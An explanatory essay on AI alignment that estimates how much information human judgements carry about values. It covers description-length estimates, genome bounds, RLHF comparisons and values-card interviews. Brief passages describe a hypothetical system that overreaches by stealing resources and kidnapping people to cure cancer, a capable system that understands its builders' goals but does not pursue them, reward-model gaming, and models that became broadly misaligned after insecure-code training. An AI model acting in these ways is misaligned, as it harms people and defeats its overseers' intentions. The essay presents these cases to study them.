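# How much human judgements can tell an AI system about values, and whether asking people or philosophers helps alignment

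## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, or what would be good for them, even when the systems become more capable than their builders. Part of this work is telling a system what counts as good. Nobody has a complete account of that, but people can answer questions about particular cases, and most will say at once that a hospital fire is bad and a patient's recovery is good. Moral philosophers answer harder questions of the same kind for a living. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now generate answers to these questions too, cheaply and at any hour.

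Suppose a programmer is building a system that will choose between plans on its own. He can ask a neighbour, a professor of ethics or a language model whether an outcome is good, and will get an opinion on any outcome he can describe. Such a question is a query when he uses the answer as evidence about what is good. It is not obvious what he would gain from unlimited queries. The answers must contain some information about values, but perhaps far less than a full description would need. Even with every answer, he might not know how to build a system that acts on them.

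In 2023 this became a public dispute. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued in an online forum that people could simply ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which outcomes were good, and that some researchers ought to find this more encouraging than they did. He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had worked on alignment for many years. All three replied that he had misunderstood what they thought was hard, and critics pointed out that a program could just as well phone a random person and ask them. Barnett answered that they had misread him. A year later he stood by the content of his post but regretted its wording. Much of the thread is people trying to work out what the other side meant, which is one reason to define the terms before going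 into the arguments.

### Measuring what an answer tells

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A good question halves the number of remaining candidates, so twenty good questions are enough to find one object among 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576.

A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made it the unit for information sent through any channel. It takes k bits to pick one possibility out of 2 to the power k, so each further bit doubles the number of possibilities a questioner can tell apart. Ten bits distinguish about a thousand possibilities, thirty distinguish about a billion, and thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out any person alive.

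However, a yes-or-no answer provides a full bit of information only if both answers were equally likely beforehand, so easy moral questions make poor queries. If a programmer asks whether it is good to torture a child for fun, the answer "no" teaches the programmer almost nothing, because every serious candidate for a description of human values already implies it.

The number of bits needed to convey human values also depends on what the receiver knows before the first query. A Polish television version of Twenty Questions ended after two mathematicians on the panel began asking whether the word came before or after a given point in the alphabet. They could find almost any word in under twenty questions without learning anything about the object until the end. The trick worked because they and the quizmaster had the same dictionary in mind. Someone with no dictionary would have learned only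 the word's position in an unknown list from the same bits.

### Describing, representing and aiming

A value specification is an explicit function or procedure that a programmer can run, which takes an outcome and returns how good it is. Some authors call the task of finding one value identification. *Value identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes this as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and telling them apart from the rest. A kind and sensible woman is not a value specification, because nobody can copy her judgement out of her head and attach it to a machine. A formula would qualify if it were right, and so would a very long list of rules. One topic of the 2023 thread was whether a program that merely forwards the question to somebody else qualifies.

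A thought experiment in *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) shows how a specification might grow out of queries. A programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more explanation, a person living in a simulated world. The programmer then has to say that friends should be real and beliefs true, and the system asks what makes a human relationship good. At each step the programmer supplies a fact that the system could not have worked out from the earlier answers. Yudkowsky calls this a very bad example and offers it only for the intuition. It makes it plausible that the list of such facts is long, but doesn't indicate how long, and the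 system in the story starts out knowing remarkably little about people.

Writing a description is one of three tasks that discussions of alignment often fail to distinguish. A research agenda that MIRI published in the mid-2010s separates them fairly clearly, using the example of a superintelligent system whose builders have told it to cure cancer. The system does so by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the natural world and kidnapping test subjects. The builders had wanted a cure with nothing bad done along the way.

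One task is to describe what is good, which for this system means putting the missing part of the instruction into a form a machine can use. According to the agenda, writing out the operators' full intentions is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", because those intentions are vague and depend on context and shared culture.

Another is to get a system to represent what is good. This concerns its predictive model, the part of the system that represents how the world is, including what people would say about it. The agenda is more hopeful here, and compares the task to recognising cats in photographs. No programmer can write down a rule for this, but a program can learn to do it from examples, and it might learn about values in a similar way. According to the agenda, such a system is likely to run into cases that its examples leave open, and should notice them and ask its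 operators.

The remaining task is to get a system to aim at what is good. This depends on its motivation, meaning what its choices work towards, rather than on what it can represent or report. MIRI's agenda holds that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals may not pursue them unless it is built to, just as people who know that sex evolved for reproduction still use contraceptives.

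The tax code, for example, is a description of what people owe. A good accountant has a representation of it that is in some ways better than the text, because she can say how it applies to arrangements its drafters never considered. A crooked accountant has the same knowledge and uses it to help clients pay less than they owe. Nobody could tell the two apart by testing them on the code. Rewriting the code more clearly would not make the crooked accountant honest, though it might make her easier to catch.

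### How a language model comes to give moral answers

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, set more or less at random. Its developers first train it to predict text. The training program feeds it passages from websites, books and computer code, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The error can be measured in bits. It is one bit if the model gave the right continuation a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave one eighth. Training repeats this over trillions of pieces of text and lowers the average error.

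That text is full of people praising and blaming one another, quarrelling over wills, reviewing novels and writing to advice columns. A network that predicts it well has to encode a great deal about what people approve of, even if nobody labels any of it as moral instruction. The network also has to encode how people write when they are cruel or mistaken. After this stage alone, a model will continue a bigot's speech as readily as a sermon, because it has been trained only to predict the text.

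Developers then train the model on judgements about how it ought to respond. In the simplest method, people write good replies to sample requests and the model learns to predict those replies. Another method uses comparisons: the model produces two replies to one request and a person picks the better. Such a choice carries at most one bit, and people make it slowly, so developers use the collected choices to train a reward model, which scores replies and stands in for the people. It is usually a copy of a language model altered to put out a single number. A common rule turns the scores of two replies, r(A) and r(B), into a predicted choice:

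probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If A leads by one point, the model predicts that they will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A leads by three points, about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point, because optimising hard for the score tends to produce replies that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

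A model can also make most of the judgements, using principles that developers write down. The model compares replies against these principles, and developers train on those comparisons. Recent models are also trained at length on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematical problems and software that must pass its tests. This training makes them more capable and involves hardly any direct judgement about what is good.

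When somebody asks a chatbot whether an outcome is good, it draws on knowledge of what people say about such things, which it gained largely by predicting text. Its choice of answer and tone also owes much to the people who compared replies and to the company that wrote the principles. In that sense, asking a model is an indirect way of asking a great many people, most of whom did not know they were being consulted.

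### What people say they value, and what they would value

One commenter who had read the 2023 thread concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". In the commenter's view, Barnett and most of those who wrote in meant stated values, which one learns by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. The commenter thought the MIRI researchers meant idealised values, or something closer to what people would arrive at after a long process of learning, argument and moral invention. GPT-4 or a passer-by could supply stated values, but working out idealised values would, in the commenter's estimate, take original thinking about as difficult as new science. The commenter was not even certain that the notion of idealised values was coherent. Barnett agreed that a machine meant to run the world by itself would need more than ordinary judgement,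 but thought that one built for limited tasks would not.

The life of John Newton, who wrote the words of "Amazing Grace", shows how far the two can diverge. In the early 1750s Newton was captain of English slave ships. Most of the respectable people he knew saw the trade as ordinary business, and he later recalled having felt no scruple about its lawfulness. By 1788 he was a clergyman, and that year he published a pamphlet condemning the trade and confessing his part in it. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. A careful survey of English opinion in 1752 would have correctly reported the stated values of the day, but a machine built to follow them would have continued to ship slaves. Surveying ten times as many Englishmen would have made the result more precise without changing it.

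Idealised values are always relative to some account of what good reflection is. Newton's idealised values might seem to be the ones he held in 1788, but other men had the same decades to think and went on defending the slave trade. Counting his change of mind as an improvement and their constancy as a failure requires such an account. MIRI's agenda mentions a proposal to have a system work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think, but adds that making this precise is difficult and still mostly a matter for philosophy. It is easy to specify more time, but harder to specify which information the operators should have and how it should change their views.

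Stated values also differ in kind. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates doing what a person literally instructs from doing what the person intends, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. In the slave-ship case, attending to the captain's intention would not have helped, because he intended exactly what he said. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds the preferences that people reveal by choosing or clicking, which developers rely on heavily in practice. Such preferences can rest on false beliefs. They can also be adaptive, as when someone has stopped wanting what she never had a chance of getting.

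Even granting this, researchers disagree about how much weight preferences deserve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of the values, norms and reasons people construct them from, but not as the target of alignment. On this view, anyone who asks people what they prefer needs a theory of how the answers relate to those values, norms and reasons. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, go further and doubt that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences at all, remarking that sadists have preferences too. If their doubt is justified, even a perfect measurement of human preferences might not show what AI systems should be aligned with.

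## How long a description of human values would have to be

Even if people agreed on which values an AI system ought to have, a programmer who set out to write them down would first want to know whether the text would fill a page or a library.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a very short description because one line of code can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, yet a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so looking random is weak evidence of a long description. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so a program that works only sets an upper limit on the description length.

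A program for values need not be perfect, but it does have to finish running. The quantity of interest is therefore something like this:

K(V, e, T) = length in bits of the shortest program that ranks outcomes as V does, with error at most e, in at most T steps

Here V stands for the values in question. Allowing a larger error e or a longer running time T can shorten the program but never lengthen it. People who estimate the size of human values rarely state e and T, and they often mean different things by V.

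### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky uses "complexity of value" to mean the thesis that no short program, written without further access to people, would rank outcomes acceptably. The thesis would be easy to refute without several conditions he includes in his full statement. The program must contain the preferences themselves, so an instruction to ask somebody does not count. Its developers must be able to know that it works, since a short program that happened to be right would be useless to anyone who couldn't recognise it. It must achieve a reasonable share of the possible value, and the developers must be able to run it by practical and acceptable means.

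Yudkowsky illustrates this last condition with a very simple computer of perhaps 100 internal states that might pick out human values by re-running evolution. It would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out rather like humanity. If the machine used two symbols, its rule table would have 200 entries of about nine bits each. The description of human values would then be about 1,800 bits long, the size of two or three English sentences. Running it would take an absurd amount of computing power and would create and destroy an enormous number of thinking beings.

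The thesis does not include a specific length. Yudkowsky sometimes speaks of a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) specification of worthwhile happiness, but only as an illustration.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that people value many things. He borrows the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that freedom can't be dropped from the list as just a means to happiness. People with a little more freedom are often a little happier, but a powerful machine built only to maximise happiness would have better options than freedom, such as a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. This argument works well for freedom but is less persuasive for a good reputation, which some people might give up if it brought them nothing else.

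Evolution gives another reason to expect a long description. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene, which is a simple criterion to state. But as *Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) points out, nobody had an explicit concept of that criterion before the twentieth century, and the human brain makes sex pleasant whether or not it could produce a child. Selection left people with an assortment of desires that had served their ancestors, and there is no obvious reason to expect a short summary of them.

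Factual reasoning seems to be different. Early humans needed to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and their descendants worked out how the planets move. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the same few principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and those that fit the evidence, work for both problems. If values have no such core, a system that learned to act well in three kinds of situation might still act badly in a fourth.

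He also argues that most long strings have no short description. There are 2 to the power 8,000 possible strings of 1,000 bytes and only 2 to the power 7,920 of 990 bytes, so at most about one string in 10 to the power 24 could shrink by ten bytes or more. His own upper limit, fewer than one in 1,024, is correct but much higher than it needs to be. He concludes that clever reductions of all value to one principle will probably fail. However, the calculation applies to strings drawn at random, and human values, like the digits of pi, did not come about that way.

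Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, adds an argument that goes back to David Hume. For any mind that prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe of paperclips, we can describe another with the same knowledge and the opposite preference. So values contain information that knowledge of the world does not supply. The argument implies very little about how much information that is, because a single bit is enough to reverse a preference.

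### The case for a shorter description

Jeremy Bentham thought that pleasure was the only thing good in itself. If he was right, a description of values needs to do little more than define pleasure and say how to add it up. Most moral philosophers reject his view, but there is a subtler argument that values are simple. One early critic of Yudkowsky suggested that what he himself would want after reflection might be simpler than his present habits, which are full of accidents of appetite and upbringing. In that case, idealised values could have a shorter description than stated ones. Another reader answered that a brain holds a great deal of data, and that expecting it all to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. This answer is stronger against the claim that stated values are simple than against the claim that idealised ones are, because reflection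 can discard values. Reflection can also add them. John Newton, for example, came to object to the slave trade late in life, though he had not at thirty.

A more promising argument is that most of the description would be about the world rather than the values themselves. *Broad picture of human values* describes a mind whose values are quite simple if-then rules operating on a very detailed model of the world. "Comfort a crying child" is a short rule for anyone who already knows what children and crying are. A capable AI system would need that knowledge anyway, so describing the values to it might take little additional text, even if a description from scratch would be long.

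Some findings about language models seem to suggest that human values have a short description, though it is easy to read too much into them. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. Adjusting a network's internal activity along one direction, or a few, was often enough to control the whole change. One reader inferred that human values must be fairly simple. Another objected that the numbers that define the direction mean nothing without the rest of the network. The model probably has a direction for elephants too, but sending an alien a single number would not explain what an elephant is.

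The size of a whole network gives an upper limit on how long a description of its rough grasp of goodness would have to be. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 64 billion bits, and those bits also encode French grammar and everything else the model has learned.

### Counting the genome

Human DNA gives another upper limit. It is a chain of base pairs, each of which takes one of four values and so holds two bits. Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), starts from there:

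3.1 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits

A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, which together make about 12 billion bits. The copies are nearly identical, and the best compression programs reduce a single copy by about a quarter, so the total falls to about 4.6 billion bits. It can fall below 120 million bits if the receiver already has a typical human genome, but the shorter description covers only how one person differs from others and leaves out whatever all people share.

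Much of the remaining DNA may do nothing useful. Cells translate only about 1 per cent of it into protein, and more than half is repeated sequences. Dynomight guesses that one could remove between 75 and 98 per cent and still get a person who looked and behaved the same, which leaves between 240 million and 3 billion bits. The published total is twice as large because the calculation multiplies by two bits per base pair twice.

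The next step is to subtract the DNA that people share with other organisms. It seems reasonable to leave out the genes that let a cell burn sugar, which plants also have. Subtracting everything shared with chimpanzees, whose DNA is about 96 per cent identical to human DNA, would leave about 250 million of the 6.2 billion bits, but it would remove too much. The fear of pain and the attachment of mothers to infants presumably depend on DNA that chimpanzees share, and a description of human values that omitted them would be a poor one.

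One can also subtract whatever has nothing to do with the brain. An older calculation treats the body's proteins as the bottleneck and estimates that they contain 2.4 million or 32 million bits of information, depending on the model. It assigns 2 per cent of this to what makes people more intelligent than other animals, leaving roughly 50,000 to 650,000 bits. The calculation is about intelligence rather than values, and the 2 per cent is a guess, but it shows that a few plausible subtractions can reduce billions of bits to thousands.

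The genome could limit the design of a brain even though it is far shorter than a full description of one. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern quotes an estimate of 8,000 terabytes for storing one brain as a network of neurons, more than ten million times the size of the compressed genome. In a discussion of *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, one reader compared DNA to the seed number from which a computer game generates a whole landscape. Another replied that generating a landscape does not automatically produce useful design, because a player would have to try about 2 to the power 100 seeds to get a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify.

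*Oversimplification when generalizing from DNA* objects that DNA cannot produce a human being without an egg cell and a womb. A strict count would have to include them, although DNA encodes most of the proteins they are made of. The genome also leaves out experience, which is a larger gap. A newborn has hardly any of an adult's values, so the genome at best puts an upper limit on the information people start with, and an adult's values may take far more bits to describe.

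### Values and what generates them

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, based his estimate on the distinction between human values and their generators, the inherited machinery that produces values from experience. He agrees that human values are not algorithmically simple, but thinks their generators could be. This machinery has to fit into the genome alongside the instructions for livers and skin. Wentworth set aside the genes he took to be mere biology, such as those people share with plants. He concluded that the part of the machinery a system could not learn from its environment amounts to no more than tens or hundreds of things, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

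A crude face detector responds to two dark patches above a third. Storing that pattern as a thirty-by-thirty grid of black or white squares takes 900 bits, and the circuit that uses it would take more. If each such detector takes 1,000 to 10,000 bits, Wentworth's total would be between ten thousand and several million bits.

Language works in a similar way. Genes don't specify its words, and the same child would learn French if raised in Lyon or Japanese if raised in Osaka. Gwern cites an estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi that a speaker's knowledge of a language is about 1.5 megabytes, or 12 million bits, most of it the meanings of words. Speakers learn nearly all of that from other people.

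There is also reason to expect the inherited part to be simple. Brains learn their concepts, and the concept of death probably involves different neurons in different people, so DNA could not specify wiring from those exact neurons to fear. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* concludes that the genome encodes relatively simple machinery, such as a learning method, a system of rewards and settings for different brain regions. One researcher who studies the brain's reward circuitry guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, whereas describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

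If Wentworth is right, someone who understood the generators could run them in an AI system on the kind of data people grow up with. The system should then arrive at human values, within the usual variation among people in similar surroundings.

Several people objected that much of the content of human values comes from culture. Stone Age people had much the same genes as modern people but different values, and one reader doubted that a child raised without any culture would even be generally intelligent. Wentworth found this plausible, but answered that culture is part of the environment, so the system would receive it as data. His estimate then still holds, but it covers only the learner and not the upbringing, which somebody still has to choose. The same generators, given an upbringing in the England of 1750, could produce a slave-ship captain who saw nothing wrong with his work.

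Another objection was that he had excluded too much biology. A thyroid disorder alters a person's mood, and so alters what they say they value. People might also care about different things if they felt no pain, saw ultraviolet light or went through adolescence in two days. These examples undermine the rule that any gene found in plants is irrelevant. But they may not raise the total much, since describing how a hormone affects mood should take far fewer bits than describing the gland. The same critic added that developers want preferences in a form that helps a system make decisions, rather than in the format of genes.

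### A description that a machine could use

Roger Dearnaley has also written about how large human values are. He starts with the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, plus some biochemistry and facts about the Earth. This comes to around 10 gigabytes, or roughly 10 to the power 11 bits, which he thinks may be ten or a hundred times too high. With unlimited computing power, someone could use this information to simulate whole societies and study their values in as much detail as they liked. But a description that takes vast computation to unpack is useless in practice. A system only slightly more capable than people could be dangerous long before it could simulate a single person atom by atom, and it would need the information in a form it could read.

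Dearnaley therefore estimates how much text such a system would need. His high estimate is 100 gigabytes to a terabyte, enough for 100 textbooks of a thousand pages each on each of 100 subjects, from medicine to sociology. His low estimate is based on zookeepers, who keep most animals alive without simulating them. He thinks ten long books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine would cover one species, which is about 100 megabytes of text, or a gigabyte with good illustrations. He reaches a similar figure for what parents know about raising children. His range is thus 100 megabytes to a terabyte, or roughly a billion to ten trillion bits.

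Dearnaley's figures are for something much more modest than a full account of human values, which he suspects would be "truly vast" in any usable format. The text only has to start a cautious system off well enough that it keeps people alive, listens to their complaints and goes on learning. He also assumes that the system already has a language model that can simulate how people would react. On the other hand, he counts the whole of a medical textbook, most of which is about kidneys and bacteria. A reader who already knew the medicine would need only the small part about what patients care about, so his figures are probably too high as a measure of values alone.

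### How much individuals add

The estimates so far assume a single set of human values, although people disagree. Describing each person's values from scratch would make the total billions of times larger, but Gwern's argument suggests this is unnecessary. Gwern asks how much information it would take to turn a computer copy of an average brain into a copy of a particular person's, and concludes that it is far less than describing a whole brain would take.

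A human genome takes about a gigabyte to store. The difference between one person's genome and a reference copy takes about 125 megabytes with one method and perhaps only a megabyte with better ones. Experience adds more information, but the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from tests of reading and picture memory that an adult retains only about a billion bits. An IQ test and a personality questionnaire yield 1 to 100 bits, enough to predict a surprising amount about someone's life.

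Gwern was writing about personal identity, and a difference of a few bits can change a person's values a lot. For example, it takes one bit to record whether someone thinks eating animals is wrong. Even so, the argument makes it likely that most of a description of human values would cover what people have in common.

### The estimates compared

The table converts the estimates to bits, using 1,000 to 10,000 bits per face detector for Wentworth's estimate and about 100 bits per line for pseudocode.

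| Estimate | Bits | What it describes | Accuracy | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hypothetical 100-state machine | about 1,800 | A process that re-runs evolution | A species rather like humanity | Far beyond anything feasible |
| Wentworth | 10 thousand to several million | Generators of values | Within ordinary variation among people in similar surroundings | Enough to learn from something like a human upbringing |
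| Reward circuitry in pseudocode | 100 thousand to 1 million | Inherited drives | A rough guess | As for Wentworth |
| Dynomight | 240 million to 3 billion | The working part of a person's DNA | A person who looks and behaves the same | Simulation of a growing body |
| An adult's likes in pseudocode | 100 million to 100 billion | Learned desires | A rough guess | Modest |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | 64 billion | Everything the model has learned | As good as the model's judgement | One ordinary graphics card |
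| Dearnaley, from genomes | about 100 billion | Humans and their crops | As high as one likes | Simulation of whole societies |
| Dearnaley, from textbooks | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Enough to start a cautious learner | At worst, the standard of a zoo | A system slightly more capable than people |
| Gwern | 8 million to 1 billion | One person's genetic differences from a reference copy | Nearly exact | Modest, if the reference copy is available |

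Much of the spread in the estimates arises because a shorter description can take more computation to use. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work out all those moves from the rules. Tables that list the best move directly take up many terabytes, even though they cover only positions with seven pieces or fewer. The genome is like the rules, and Dearnaley's library is closer to the tables. The two figures don't contradict each other, since a short program that nobody can run may describe the same thing as a long one that somebody can.

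The rest of the spread comes from differences in what the descriptions cover. Wentworth's generators omit everything a person learns, while Dearnaley's textbooks include much that is not about values. The standard of accuracy also varies, from requiring a person who behaves identically to requiring only that the person's keeper has read the right manuals. None of these people measured values directly, and several of the figures rest on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Estimates between a hundred million and ten trillion bits are the relevant ones for a programmer who wants something he could run on the computers he has.

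## How many bits one human answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a programmer who needs a hundred million bits about human values must ask at least a hundred million yes-or-no questions. The programmer will need more than that, because people make mistakes and their answers are often predictable, and both reduce the information an answer carries. Far fewer questions might be enough if people can explain their answers, or if the system already has most of the information.

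### The cost of mistakes

Suppose the programmer shows someone two replies from a chatbot and asks which is better. Before hearing the answer, he thinks either choice equally likely. The person picks the reply they would prefer after careful thought, except that in a fraction e of cases, scattered at random, they pick the other one. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that one noisy answer can carry on average. Here it is

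capacity = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

H(e), the binary entropy, is the average number of bits it would take to tell the programmer whether an answer was a mistake. Nobody tells him, so he has to subtract those bits from the one bit he received. If the person never errs, he gets the full bit. If e is one half, the answers are no more informative than coin tosses, and the capacity is zero. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, provided the programmer knows to reverse the answers.

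A person who is right 75 per cent of the time has an error rate of 0.25. The entropy is then 0.81 bits, so each answer carries about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. The amount is this small because the programmer can't tell which answers are wrong.

Developers rarely know how accurate people's answers are, because they have no list of correct ones. What they can measure is how often two people agree. The contractors who compared replies for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Two people with the same error rate agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 75 per cent of the time,

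(1 − e)² + e² = 0.75

This gives an error rate of about 0.15, so each answer carries about 0.40 bits. A programmer who mistook the agreement rate for the accuracy rate would underestimate the information by more than half.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If two people both choose the longer reply without reading either one, they will agree perfectly and the programmer will learn nothing about quality. The calculation also counts every disagreement as a mistake, although two people may disagree because they have different values.

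A measurement from a simpler task falls between the two figures. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the right answers. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars. There is no obvious reason to expect people to be equally good at judging angles and values, but this result suggests that a few tenths of a bit is a reasonable guess for a quick comparison.

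### Counting the comparisons

The number of comparisons the programmer needs depends on what the system starts with. The conditional description length of human values is their description length when the program can also use something already available, such as a trained language model. Nobody knows how long that is. The table includes targets of a thousand and a million bits, which would be plausible if the model already contained nearly everything. It also includes the lowest and highest estimates for a description that somebody could run. The last column assumes 0.40 bits per answer, one comparison a minute and a working year of 2,000 hours.

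| Target in bits | Comparisons at 0.19 bits each | Comparisons at 0.40 bits each | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5,300 | 2,500 | About a week |
| 1 million | 5.3 million | 2.5 million | 21 years |
| 100 million | 530 million | 250 million | 2,100 years |
| 10 trillion | 53 trillion | 25 trillion | 210 million years |

A company could easily pay for the first target, and a large company could pay for the second. The last would take about fifty hours of work from every person alive.

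Even these figures are optimistic. To reach them, the programmer would have to ask questions that each halved the remaining candidates. Some of those questions would be like "Is the correct description of your values in the first half of this list?", which nobody could answer. The questions people can answer give overlapping information, so he would have to ask more of them.

Public collections of comparisons carry much less than a million bits. Xing used 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Visitors declared a tie in 31 per cent of cases. At 0.40 bits each, the remaining 40,000 or so votes carry at most about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes, which is roughly a page of plain text. At the same rate, a widely used set of about 170,000 comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022 would carry about 68,000 bits.

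Much of that information isn't about values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second reply. The choice is mostly evidence of which reply was correct, and perhaps slight evidence of whether this person likes advice.

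Developers still get useful reward models from collections of this size, probably because the language model they start from already represents the difference between a helpful reply and a rude one. In the simplest design, the comparisons only have to determine how much weight to give each feature that the language model computes. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 such features for one model with 7 billion parameters. At four bits per weight, specifying all the weights would take about 16,000 bits. Most developers also adjust the rest of the network, but it already works before they start.

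### Rankings, essays and interviews

A programmer can also ask people to rank several replies. Four replies have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most 4.6 bits. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, which raises the maximum to 18.5 bits. Nine replies also make 36 pairs, and a programmer who treated each pair as a separate comparison would count up to 36 bits. This would count some of the information twice, because anyone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C.

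A free-text answer can carry far more bits. Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, after accounting for how predictable each letter is from the text before it. A hundred-word answer would then carry about 500 bits, compared with 400 for a thousand quick comparisons at 0.40 bits each. But most of those bits reflect the writer's choice of words. If one person writes that the girl ought to decide for herself and another that it's her decision, they have given the programmer the same opinion in different words. A person's second sentence also tends to support the first, so a reader who has understood the first can often guess the second. And a hundred people who write about the same dilemma will repeat one another a great deal.

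A study of 500 Americans lets us roughly estimate how many bits one answer can carry. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The first came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the second from a parent who wanted a ten-year-old to stop playing on his computer and do his homework, and the third from a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

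The interviewer, GPT-4, was told to get past slogans. If a participant wrote that abortion was murder, it might ask about a choice they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to when making it. It then drafted a "values card", a title and a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card. They then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The median participant took 15 minutes to do all of this. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 distinct values joined by 100 links, where each link meant that a majority judged one value wiser than another in a given context.

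Given the list of 85 values, identifying the one a participant holds takes at most 6.4 bits. Three votes with three possible answers each add at most 4.8 bits, so the fifteen-minute interview has a ceiling of about 11 bits. Fifteen one-minute comparisons have a ceiling of 15 bits and carry about 6 after allowing for mistakes. By this count, interviewing someone about their reasons yields about as much information as having them choose the better reply for the same length of time.

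But the interviews also produced the list itself. A card runs to about 60 words, so 85 of them contain perhaps 30,000 bits, or 60 bits per participant. Comparisons alone, however many, would not have given the programmer cards he could read. Some of the 30,000 bits came from GPT-4, though, which worded the cards and wrote stories intended to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. If people would have accepted almost any well-told story, their votes carry very little information. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias is an obvious drawback.

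A better argument for asking about reasons is that a reason can apply to questions nobody has asked yet. A comparison shows which of two replies someone preferred for a girl considering an abortion, while a card that recommends helping her find people with more experience of life could also guide a reply to someone thinking of leaving the army. Klingefjord and colleagues tested this by showing participants a mixture of cards from their own question and the other two, and asking which would be wise to apply. Participants selected 38.2 per cent of the cards from their own question and 38.3 per cent of the others. This is encouraging, but the software chose cards similar to the participant's own value, so participants would probably like them whichever question they came from. Cards vague enough to suit any question would also have produced this result.

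### Choosing what to ask

The programmer can get more information from each answer by asking questions whose answers he can't predict. If he is 95 per cent sure that people will say no, a perfectly reliable answer carries only 0.29 bits on average. With an error rate of 15 per cent it carries about 0.08 bits, a fifth of what he would get if he thought yes and no equally likely. When an answer surprises him, he can't easily tell whether it reflects the person's view or a click on the wrong button.

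Liu and colleagues give a more general rule for reward models. If p is the probability that a person chooses the first reply, then

information about the scores ∝ p (1 − p) × (difference between the replies)²

The first part is largest when p is 50 per cent. It falls to about a fifth of its maximum when p is 95 per cent, and to about a twenty-fifth when p is 99 per cent. The second part measures how far the two replies differ in the features the model uses. Two poems that differ by a comma will split opinion evenly, but the result provides hardly any information. A good question offers two very different replies, such as a blunt answer and a tactful one to somebody whose novel is bad, when the programmer can't predict which people will choose.

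One way to find such questions is to score all the available comparisons by how uncertain the current reward model's predictions are, ask about the most uncertain one, retrain the model and repeat. Another is to choose a whole batch at once so that the questions do not duplicate each other. Batch methods usually treat the reward model as simpler than it is, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good this approximation is for deep networks. Developers can also choose whom to ask. A nurse may be very reliable about medical advice and no better than anyone else about poetry, so the best question for one person may yield little information from another.

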